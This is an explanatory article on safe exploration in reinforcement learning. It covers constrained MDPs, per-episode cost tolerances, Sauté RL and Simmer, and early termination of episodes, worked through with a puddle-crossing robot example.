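# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: stopping an episode when a safety tolerance is exceeded

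## Reinforcement learning under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Such agents have beaten the best human Go players, controlled complex robots and chosen what social media users see.

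Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a robot learning in a real room or a controller learning on a real power grid can do damage before it has learned what to avoid. Safe exploration is the study of how to let such an agent try out actions while keeping the harm it does within a stated tolerance.

### The basic terms

Suppose a robot has 12 steps to cross a room with puddles on the floor. At each step it is in some state, which comprises everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. In this example, the state is the square the robot stands on and the number of steps it has left. The robot then takes an action, which is a move to a neighbouring square. A policy, usually written π, is the rule for picking an action in each state. It may be fixed (the robot always moves left from a given state) or partly random (it moves left from that state three times in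 ten). An episode is one run of the task, from the starting square until the robot reaches the other side or runs out of steps. The robot then goes back to the start and tries again.

The robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and +20 for arriving, which ends the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a six-step route has a return of 20 − 6 = 14, and wandering for all 12 steps without arriving has a return of −12. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, meaning the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

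Many papers give less weight to rewards further in the future. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The puddle example does not discount rewards (γ = 1). With γ = 0.9, the six-step route would be worth about 7.1 instead of 14, and a ten-step route about 1.2 instead of 10. A low discount factor therefore favours rewards that come sooner.

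The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. At the start of the six-step route, the value is 14. Three steps later it is 17, because only three steps of −1 remain before the reward of 20. An agent does not know these values in advance and has to estimate them from experience. It must therefore explore by trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they lead to.

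A common method, ε-greedy exploration, has the agent take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods of this sort are "blind to the risk of actions". With ε = 0.1, a robot that already knows a dry route still takes at least one random action in its first ten steps in about 65% of episodes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Where the route runs beside a puddle, one random action can put the robot in the water.

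### Counting harm separately

So far, the robot has no information that puddles are bad. Its designer therefore adds a cost, a number separate from the reward, which here is 1 for each puddle square the robot enters. The designer also sets a tolerance, the most cost the robot may incur, which papers also call the budget, limit or threshold. In the example the tolerance is 1, and three routes lead across the room.

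| Route | Steps | Cost | Return | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 2 | 14 | No |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 11 | Yes |
| Long | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |

On the short route, the robot enters puddle squares at steps 3 and 4. The first brings its cost to 1, which is within the tolerance, and the second brings it to 2, which is a violation.

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and it is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its tolerance. Its standard reference is a book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats a single controller with several objectives,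 such as short delays and high throughput, and looks for the controller that minimises one cost while the others stay below given limits. Reinforcement learning took over the same structure, with a reward to maximise in place of the main cost. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, write it for an episode of H steps as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le C$$

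where r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and C is the tolerance. In words: among all policies whose expected total cost is at most C, find the one with the highest expected return. A policy that breaks the limit is out of the running, however high its return.

For the robot, this rules out the short route and leaves the middle route as the best single route. However, the formula limits only the average cost, so the robot can do better by tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode and taking the short route on heads and the long route on tails. Its expected cost is then exactly 1 and its expected return is 12, compared with 11 for the middle route, but it still goes through two puddles in half of its episodes. If the tolerance has to hold in every episode, the coin toss is not allowed and the middle route is best. Whoever sets a tolerance therefore also has to decide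 what it applies to.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not the same thing

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for every puddle square, instead of imposing a separate constraint, lets any ordinary learning algorithm handle the task, but no penalty makes the middle route score highest. With a penalty of λ per puddle square, the short route scores 14 − 2λ, the middle route 11 − λ and the long route 10. The short route scores highest when λ is below 2, and the long route does when λ is above 2. The middle route would need λ to be above 3 to beat the short route and below 1 to beat the long one.

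*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains that a fixed penalty can reach only those trade-offs that lie on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. On a plot of return against cost, the straight line from the long route to the short one passes through a return of 12 at a cost of 1. The middle route, with a return of 11, lies below that line, so no fixed penalty can make it the best choice. The same failure appears in a problem with a single variable, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, which uses up the allowance exactly. If a penalty c · sin x replaces the constraint, the minimum is at π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which stays further below the limit than necessary and gives cos x its largest value. In convex problems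 a correct penalty does exist, but the designer has to know its value beforehand.

Allowing random policies does not make the penalty work either. At λ = 2, choosing between the short and long routes by coin toss scores 10, but so does always taking the short route, so the penalised reward does not favour either policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example of the same difficulty. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

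Suppose the designer instead uses fixed rewards of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, so the agent spends half its time in the two regions combined, less than the required two thirds. If w is above 1, the best policy stays in one region and never visits the other. If w equals 1, every policy scores the same.

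A tolerance is also more practical in that the designer specifies the desired outcome directly. A penalty sets how much reward offsets each unit of harm, so the outcome depends on everything else in the reward. Suppose the designer of the puddle task sets λ = 3, which keeps the robot on the dry route, and later changes the reward for each step from −1 to −2 to make the robot hurry. Before the puddle penalty, the returns for the short, middle and long routes become 8, 2 and 0. With λ still at 3, the penalty reduces them to 2, −1 and 0, and the robot goes through both puddles every time. A tolerance of 1 would have set the same limit on harm under both step rewards.

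OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe exploration, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that designers cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too low and may learn nothing at all if it is too high.

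In practice, designers find the right penalty by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues report an example from outside reinforcement learning in which it took seven runs to find a penalty that set at least half of a neural network's parameters to zero. They also see an accountability problem, because lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as raising a tolerance does, but it is less visible and can pass for routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, where no particular level has to hold. The two approaches also overlap, since one of the main ways to solve a CMDP uses a penalty that the algorithm keeps adjusting until the tolerance is met.

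García and Fernández criticize the constrained approach because the threshold is hard to choose well and because such criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Another objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If a robot's cost function counts only puddles, knocking over a lamp adds nothing to its cost. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can come from human feedback. They also conjecture that a prohibition such as "do not strike a human" will carry over from one task to the next more easily than a reward for assembling one particular product. That is plausible, but the objection still applies to any harm that nobody thought to count.

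### Safe training and a safe final policy

The CMDP formula describes the policy that training should produce but doesn't restrict what the agent does during training. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both, since it requires safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" joins two goals, and an agent can meet one without the other. If the robot takes the short route in its first 500 episodes and then switches to the long route, its final policy has a cost of 0, but its training has a cost of 1,000 and each of those 500 episodes was a violation.

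Whether those 1,000 puddles matter depends on where the agent trained. In a simulator they harm nothing, and only the final policy has to be safe. Stopping an episode at a violation protects nobody there, though it may still help the agent learn. On a real robot, the same puddles would get water in the motors. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random early in training, because it has not yet learned what to do, while people work nearby. Training on real robots also wears out equipment and requires human supervision. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, therefore defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation".

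Training in a simulator is the simplest protection against harm from exploration when a good simulator exists. Ray and colleagues expected that one would often be unavailable, especially for systems that interact with people, and that more training would have to happen in the real world. An agent that starts in simulation may also need further training on the real machine, where its exploration can do harm.

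*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists safe exploration among the practical research problems that learning systems raise. The paper argues that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture every complex situation, but that an agent could learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously outside it. It reports that engineers at the time simply hard-coded the avoidance of known disasters. For example, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground switches from its learned policy to a fixed routine for gaining height. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong. For an agent that runs a power grid, that list could be very long, so the paper calls for more principled methods.

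Safe exploration methods need information from somewhere other than the agent's own mistakes. An agent that learns only from its own experience has to enter a dangerous state before it can identify that state as dangerous. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments, such visits can't be completely prevented without outside knowledge, such as demonstrations, advice from a teacher or a model of the task. Outside help can also make training safe but leave the final policy unsafe. For example, if a human supervisor stops a robot at the edge of every puddle, the robot can finish training without a violation and still drive into the water when the supervisor is away.

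## Deciding what the safety tolerance applies to

### Averages, episodes, steps and forbidden states

A tolerance of one puddle can apply to the average over many episodes, the total in each episode or a single step. A designer can also forbid certain states outright. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven such rules. Some need to hold only on average, while others must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The best policy for the puddle robot depends on which rule the designer chooses.

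| What the tolerance applies to | Rule for the robot | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost over episodes | At most 1 puddle on average | Short or long route by coin toss | 12 |
| Total cost in every episode | At most 1 puddle each time | Middle route | 11 |
| Cost at every step | A cost of 0 at each step | Long route | 10 |
| Forbidden states | Never enter a puddle | Long route | 10 |

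A fixed limit per step cannot express "one puddle at most". If the limit is 0, the robot must avoid every puddle. If it is 1, even the short route is allowed, because no single step on it exceeds the limit.

Trained agents, like the coin-tossing robot, can meet the tolerance on average while exceeding it in many episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. When the limit applied to the average, the car's mean cost was 24.4, but 36% of episodes went over 25, with a mean cost of 46 in those episodes. When the constraint applied only to the cost above 25 in each episode, 9% of episodes went over, and the return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

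A chance constraint falls between requiring safety on average and requiring it always. It caps the probability that an episode ever enters a forbidden state, so an episode with two puddles counts the same as an episode with one. With a cap of 10%, the robot can take the short route in one episode out of ten, for an expected return of 10.4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. The limit can guarantee the constraint because the probability of at least one visit is never greater than the expected number of visits. However, limiting the robot to 0.1 expected puddles allows the short route, which has two, in only one episode out of twenty, and the expected return drops to 10.2.

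Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter rules usually reduce reward, and that the choice depends on how much safety the application needs. Applying the tolerance to an average is enough if only the long-run total matters, for example when an operator pays for minor repairs across a large fleet, but it gives little assurance to a person standing next to one robot.

### Why the agent needs to know what it has spent

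Applying the tolerance to every episode, rather than to an average, creates a difficulty because the best action can then depend on how much of the tolerance has already been used. Suppose the floor is slippery, and in half of the episodes the robot slides into a puddle on its way to a certain square. Another puddle lies ahead, and going round it takes three extra steps. With a tolerance of 1, the robot should go straight through if it is still dry and go round if it has already slid. But in both cases it may be on the same square with the same number of steps left, which is the same state by the definition used so far. A policy that depends only on this state has to go round every time to be safe, and it loses 3 points of return in every episode in which the robot reaches the square dry.

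McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, even in a task with one state, two actions and two steps. Their rule requires the running total to stay within the budget throughout the episode. Under an average tolerance, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the ordinary state, though it may have to choose actions at random. Under their rule, the policy must also depend on the cost so far, but randomness never improves it.

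The remedy is to make the remaining tolerance part of the state. Call it z. It starts at the full tolerance C, and each step's cost reduces it:

$$z_1 = C, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

The dry robot now has z = 1 and the wet one has z = 0, so the policy can treat them differently. A negative z means a violation. The next z depends only on the current z, state and action, so the enlarged task is still a Markov decision process.

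### Sauté RL and Simmer

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) built a training method on this idea in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"). The method changes the environment but not the learning algorithm. A wrapper around the simulator tracks z and passes it to the agent along with the ordinary state. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large fixed penalty at every step instead.

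Because this penalty applies only above the tolerance, it makes the middle route score highest, which no fixed penalty per puddle could do. The middle route keeps its full return of 11, while the short route incurs the penalty after its second puddle. In theory the penalty should be infinite, because then any policy with a finite expected loss respects the tolerance with probability 1. An implementation needs a finite penalty, and the paper proves that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite case as the penalty grows. With a finite penalty, a small risk of violation can still be worth taking if the reward is large enough. In one task, penalties of 10,000 and above produced more violations than a penalty of 100, which the paper attributes to numerical problems.

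In the main test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, with a cost for coming near an unsafe angle and a cost limit of 30 per episode. Sootla and colleagues added the wrapper to three standard learning algorithms, trained each five times and ran 100 test episodes per trained policy. All episodes stayed within the limit, while methods that aim to keep the average cost within the limit exceeded it in some episodes. This is strong evidence, but it does not establish that the probability of staying within the limit is 1, since 500 episodes per algorithm without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

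On a double pendulum, agents trained with the average-based methods took risks from some starting positions and compensated by being cautious from others. On a harder Safety Gym task, a few episodes exceeded the limit even with Sauté RL, and in a few others the agent was so careful not to use up its tolerance that it performed poorly.

Sootla and colleagues also removed z from the state while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy then left part of its tolerance unused and did worse at the task. Removing z made little difference on the single pendulum, because the test episodes all started from nearly the same position and had used similar amounts of their tolerance by any given moment. Having z in the state also lets the user change the tolerance after training. The researchers trained one policy with starting tolerances drawn at random between 5 and 100, then ran it at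 40 and at 80 without retraining.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up method, Simmer, tries to reduce them by changing the tolerance as training proceeds. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, had noticed that a lower tolerance led to smaller bursts of cost. Simmer therefore starts with a strict tolerance and raises it towards the target in stages. A fixed timetable cannot react when violations occur, so the paper offers two ways to adjust it:

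- A PI controller, a standard device in control engineering, compares the observed cost with the scheduled tolerance. It then moves the tolerance in proportion to the current gap and to the sum of recent gaps.
- A small reinforcement learner decides after each round of training whether to lower, keep or raise the tolerance. It earns the most for lowering it when costs are well above the limit and for raising it when they are well below.

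On the pendulum, both cut the number of training episodes that broke the limit, compared with training at the full tolerance throughout. The controller did better, but someone has to set its timetable in advance. In six Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues raised the tolerance from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The returns were close to those of the strongest comparison method, and the cost during training was generally lower. The agent learns more slowly, however, because it in effect learns a series of policies. The pendulum runs also still began with a burst of violations. The paper calls such a burst inevitable for an agent that starts without a model of its environment, which agrees with García and Fernández's conclusion about learning from experience alone.

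### When the larger task is still solvable

Adding z increases the number of states. For the puddle robot, the number at most doubles, because a robot within its tolerance has accumulated a cost of either 0 or 1. It can grow much more when costs have many decimal places. If each of 15 steps offers a choice between a cost of 0 and some arbitrary amount, the running total can take up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 values.

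McMahan and Zhu worked out when this growth is manageable. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their proof turns the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most value within a weight limit, into a task of this kind. At each step the agent can take one item. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the knapsack's capacity is the tolerance.

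The problem is hard because the costs can be very precise. If the number of digits in each cost grows only with the logarithm of the size of the task, the number of possible totals stays moderate, and ordinary algorithms solve the enlarged task in polynomial time. Otherwise, the designer can round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the acceptable overshoot. Rounding removes at most ε/H of cost per step, so the true total exceeds the tolerance by at most ε. With 12 steps and an acceptable overshoot of 0.12, the designer rounds each cost down to a multiple of 0.01. A designer who cannot accept any overshoot can lower the tolerance by ε beforehand and give up some reward.

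In the experiments, the exact method took about a minute on a 15-step task, while rounding with a permitted overshoot of 10% took two seconds on a 100-step task. These were artificial knapsack tasks with one state, so the times are weak evidence of how fast either method would run on a robot. If designers set two or more tolerances, such as one for each kind of harm, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard. Sauté RL avoids listing every total by using a neural network to generalise across values of z, but training is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

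### Turning a total into a limit for each step

The remaining tolerance can also limit the cost of the next action. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) define a generalised safe exploration problem in which each step's cost must stay within a limit that may vary between steps. The agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step, and the limits apply during and after training. They prove that a tolerance for the total cost of every episode is a special case of this problem.

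The proof rests on the fact that costs are never negative, so the running total never falls. If it is within the tolerance at the end, it was within the tolerance all along. It is therefore enough to check that no step costs more than what is left. Write η_h for the amount left before step h, and γ_c for the discount factor on costs:

$$\eta_1 = C, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma_c}, \qquad \text{with the rule } c_h \le \eta_h \text{ at every step}$$

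Without discounting, γ_c is 1 and η is the same as z. With discounting, a later unit of cost weighs less, and dividing by γ_c converts the remainder into units of the next step. The first four steps of the short route, with a tolerance of 1, look like this:

| Step | Cost | Limit without discounting | Limit with γ_c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
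| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |

The robot may enter the first puddle, at step 3, but the second one breaks the limit in both columns. Discounting can change whether the limit is broken, however. If the two puddles came at steps 8 and 9, their discounted total would be 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.91, and the robot could enter both. Costs should not be discounted where a late puddle does as much harm as an early one. Costs were undiscounted in the Sauté RL experiments, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that their method did much worse with a discounted running total.

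A limit per step is easier to work with because the agent needs to predict only the next cost, not the total for the rest of the episode. Wachi and colleagues state that the rewriting into per-step limits does not cover limits on average cost. They include a limit on the expected number of visits to forbidden states, but only by using the policy's probability of being in such a state as the cost, and that probability cannot be determined from a single episode. The 2024 survey, which has the same lead author, instead groups this limit with those on average cost.

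An agent can obey every limit so far and still be unable to meet the next one. For example, a robot that has used up its tolerance may reach a square with puddles on every side. Wachi and colleagues describe a case where the limit is 0.1 but every available action has a safety cost of 0.5. Their algorithm, MASE, relies on an emergency stop in such cases. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with learning from recorded data, makes the set of safe states depend on the remaining tolerance, so the same state can be safe for an agent with tolerance left and unsafe for one with none.

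The rule c_h ≤ η_h also lets the agent use all of its remaining tolerance in one step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, limits each action to the remaining tolerance divided by the number of steps left. With a tolerance of 10 and 100 steps, the first action may use up to 0.1. If the agent has used only 2 after 50 steps, the limit rises to 8/50 = 0.16. A further factor lowers the limit when traffic is dense or changing quickly, and a fallback action replaces any action that would exceed it.

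Equal shares suit harms that arrive in small amounts. The puddle robot's first share would be 1/12, which rules out the middle route, because its one puddle adds a safety cost of 1 all at once. An agent that never exceeds its share leaves at least as large a share for each later step, so the limit falls only through the traffic factor or after an action exceeds its share. The paper's description of the limit as tightening when safety cost builds up is therefore only partly right.

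Tomashevskiy tested the method on four simulated driving tasks with varying traffic, using the same trained policy with and without the limits. The limits reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, so filtering actions helped. The experiment did not include a filter with a fixed limit, so it cannot show how much the changing limit contributed. The guarantee assumes that an acceptable fallback action always exists.

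### Which harms can have a budget

A tolerance that can be used up suits harms that accumulate, where each unit matters about as much as the one before. Fuel is the clearest example. McMahan and Zhu treat the tank's capacity as the budget and refuelling as a negative cost. Because refuelling lowers the total, the limit has to hold throughout the trip and not only at the end, since a car that runs out of fuel halfway cannot reach a station further on.

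Radiation exposure adds up across episodes, so the tolerance has to cover the whole training run. An agent that uses its full allowance in each of 500 episodes receives 500 times the allowed dose. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that have no episodes and tracks violations throughout learning.

A tolerance on a running total does not suit falls or overloaded joints. With a tolerance of three falls, the agent has no reason to avoid the first three if falling gets it to the goal sooner, even though the first may break the robot. A joint fails when the load at one moment is too high, however light it was before. Joint load is therefore better limited at every step, and falling is better treated as a forbidden state. Sootla and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely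 may not be good enough.

These harms are also harder to control. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) observes that a system can enforce a resource budget by removing actions that would exceed what remains, provided that doing nothing uses no resources. Collisions and dangerously low blood sugar depend on chance events after the action. A designer can set a tolerance of zero for them, but cannot guarantee it by checking how much of a resource each action uses.

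If several harms share one tolerance, the agent can cause more of one as long as it causes less of another. In one of the driving tasks that Moghimi and Ávila Pires used, the usual cost adds time in hazard zones, contact with vases and how fast vases get knocked about. When they gave each of the three its own tolerance of 15, the agent reached a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 under a single tolerance.

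All of these rules depend on the cost signal. If the puddle robot's sensor misses shallow water, the robot can drive through five shallow puddles with its remaining tolerance still at 1 and no violation recorded. A stricter limit would not help. Even when the signal is correct, an agent can learn too little from it. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that constrained methods failed to reach zero violations even with a limit of zero. When a program searched for additional costs and these were added, the final policies in the paper's Safety Gym tests committed no violations.

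Other researchers try to learn the missing rule from people. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for approaching a goal and walks into a lion that the reward function leaves out. The method infers what to avoid from demonstrations by an expert who keeps clear of the danger. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns the cost function from an evaluator's judgements of the agent's behaviour, although in the experiments the evaluator was a script with access to the true costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the tolerance as well as the cost. The learned cost can still omit a harm that the demonstrator never had to avoid or that the evaluator did not notice.

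## Stopping the episode when the tolerance is exceeded

Stopping an episode can protect the machine and teach the agent. If a supervisor cuts the puddle robot's motors when it exceeds its tolerance, the robot doesn't enter any puddles further on. The agent also loses every reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode, which gives it an incentive to avoid being stopped again. Either effect can occur alone. In a simulator, stopping matters only for training, because there is no machine to protect. On a real robot, an operator can cut the motors to protect it but leave that episode out of the training data, so the agent learns nothing from the stop.

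Some methods teach the agent to avoid violations without stopping the episode. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* ("constraints as terminations"), train a four-legged robot in simulation. When the robot breaks a limit, the learning algorithm cuts the future rewards in its calculations, but the environment does not reset and the robot keeps walking. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this virtual termination and distinguish it from sending the agent to an absorbing state, an end state it cannot leave. Virtual termination would not limit harm on a real machine, because the machine would keep moving after the violation.

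Even a real stop cannot prevent the violation that triggers it. With a tolerance of 1, the supervisor stops the puddle robot at its second puddle, which is the last one on the short route. The robot therefore still enters 1,000 puddles over the 500 training episodes on that route. Stopping at the first puddle would halve that number. In general, if each step has a cost of at most c_max, stopping keeps the total cost of every episode at or below C + c_max. This guarantee holds from the first episode, however little the agent has learned. It does not cover harm that continues after the stop, as when a walking robot is already falling.

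### The early-terminated MDP

Researchers had long stopped bad episodes as a trick to speed up learning. Sun and colleagues turned the trick into a way of solving a CMDP with ordinary learning algorithms. Their early-terminated MDP, or ET-MDP, is a task without constraints that they build from the CMDP as follows:

1. Keep a running total of the cost, b_t = c_1 + … + c_t.
2. Add an absorbing end state, s_e.
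3. While b is at most C, let the agent move between states as before. Once b is above C, send it to s_e.
4. While b is at most C, pay the original reward. Once b is above C, pay a terminal reward, r_e.

In symbols, with T as the rule that gives the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} T(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } b_t \le C \\ s_e & \text{if } b_t > C \end{cases} \qquad\quad r'_t = \begin{cases} r(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } b_t \le C \\ r_e & \text{if } b_t > C \end{cases}$$

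Taken literally, the formula replaces the reward for the violating step with r_e and gives r_e again at every step in the end state. However, Sun and colleagues add r_e only once, to the reward for the violating step, in both their proof and their training procedure. The examples here do the same.

On the short route, the puddle robot's running cost is 0, 0, 1 and 2 over the first four steps. The episode ends at step 4, after four rewards of −1, so the short route's return is now −4 + r_e. The middle and long routes never exceed the tolerance and keep their returns of 11 and 10. The middle route is now the best, as it was under Sauté RL, although here exceeding the tolerance actually ends the episode. This holds even if r_e is 0, because a robot that is stopped early misses the reward of 20 for arriving. In other tasks r_e has to be well below zero, especially where ending early would spare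 the agent further negative rewards.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a low enough r_e, the best policy in the ET-MDP is also the best policy in the CMDP. They separate policies that ever exceed the tolerance from those that never do.

A valid policy keeps b at or below C throughout the episode, so in the ET-MDP it never reaches the end state and its rewards don't change. Its return is therefore the same in both tasks.

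An invalid policy exceeds the tolerance at some step h. It collects its ordinary rewards up to that step and then the terminal reward:

$$V_{\text{ET}} = \sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e$$

An episode has at most H steps, so if the rewards are bounded, their sum has an upper limit. A low enough r_e therefore makes every invalid policy score lower than the best valid one. The best policy in the ET-MDP is then valid, and valid policies rank in the same order in both tasks.

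The argument holds only if at least one valid policy exists. If every route across the room led through two puddles, the CMDP would have no solution. The ET-MDP would still have a best policy, but that policy would exceed the tolerance. An agent can therefore find the highest-scoring policy for an ET-MDP even when the task is impossible within its limit, and no one could tell this from the score alone.

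### Averages and chance

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and that the policy is not random. Each policy therefore produces exactly one sequence of states and actions, which either stays within the tolerance or exceeds it.

Sun and colleagues start from a broader CMDP, which limits the expected cost and allows random policies. The result can fail for that problem even when the environment is deterministic. In the puddle CMDP, the best policy is the coin toss between the short and long routes, but in the ET-MDP half of its episodes end at the second puddle. Its score falls from 12 to (−4 + r_e)/2 + 10/2, or 3 + r_e/2, and the middle route becomes the best policy, with a score of 11. Because the ET-MDP enforces a tolerance on each episode, a designer who only needs to limit the average cost gets a lower return by using it.

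Some tolerances that are set as an average over episodes can't be turned into a rule for stopping a single episode. In PointGather, one of the tasks that Sun and colleagues used, a simulated agent collects apples among bombs and may hit an average of 0.1 bombs per episode, or one every ten episodes. Because the agent can't hit a fraction of a bomb, stopping when the running cost exceeds 0.1 ends every episode at its first bomb, just as a tolerance of zero would.

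If the environment itself is random, a policy can stay within the tolerance in most episodes and exceed it in a few. Its score is then the expected reward up to the end of the episode plus p · r_e, where p is the probability of a violation. Suppose the puddle robot discovers a seven-step route that is normally dry and returns 13. In one episode out of a hundred, the robot slides through two puddles and stops at step 4. The route scores

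$$0.99 \times 13 + 0.01 \times (-4 + r_e) = 12.83 + 0.01\, r_e$$

With a terminal reward of r_e = −10, this comes to 12.73, so the robot prefers the risky route to the middle one. Its choice changes only if r_e is below −183. If every route carries some risk, no value of r_e can produce a policy that never exceeds the tolerance. A very low r_e then makes the agent minimise the probability of a violation, however much return it gives up.

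The same trade-off appears in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which describes training a robot with the CaT method. Under this method, a larger violation makes the robot more likely to lose future rewards. The best policy generally still allows some violations when the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination.

Milosevic and colleagues worked out more generally what such methods optimise. They give each step a probability of continuing, which falls when the agent breaks a limit, and weight each reward by the probability that the agent has survived so far. This solves a problem with a limit on the probability of survival, but they prove that it does not, in general, solve one with a limit on total cost.

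Two agents can have nearly the same probability of surviving an episode but very different average costs. In a simplified example, an episode continues after a cost c with probability e^(−c), so an episode with total cost G survives with probability e^(−G). An agent whose episodes always cost 1 survives with probability 0.37. Another agent, with no cost in 37% of its episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the rest, survives with almost the same probability, but its average cost is about 630. Milosevic and colleagues identify a special pattern of costs for which survival probability does determine average cost. Outside that pattern, a designer who cares about total cost has to measure it directly.

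The proof also covers only policies that ignore the running cost b, even though stopping the episode depends on b. In a deterministic task with a fixed start, ignoring b does not reduce the return as long as the state includes the number of steps left, because a given policy always reaches a given state with the same b. On the slippery floor, it does reduce the robot's return. Ignoring b also makes the task confusing, since the same action in the same state sometimes ends the episode and sometimes does not.

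McMahan and Zhu's policies, which depend on the cumulative cost, avoid this weakness for budgets that must hold throughout an episode, even under random dynamics. McMahan's later paper, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also covers limits on the average cost and on the probability of a violation. Its algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a policy that achieves at least the optimal return and exceeds the tolerance by at most a chosen ε.

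### What stopping saves

Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it. A simulated walker that earns reward for moving forward gains nothing by falling over, so a rule against falling is loose. Stopping the episode at each fall leaves the best policy unchanged and saves the time the walker would have spent on the ground. A constraint is tight if it changes the best policy. The puddle robot's tolerance of 1 is tight, because the robot would otherwise take the short route.

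Stopping can also reduce how much the agent has to learn. Sun and colleagues analyse a case in which certain states are forbidden, entering one incurs a cost of 1, and the agent cannot leave once it has entered. The tolerance is zero, so the first cost ends the episode and there is no need to track a running total of costs. The agent has to learn only about the permitted states and the single end state, not about what happens inside the forbidden region.

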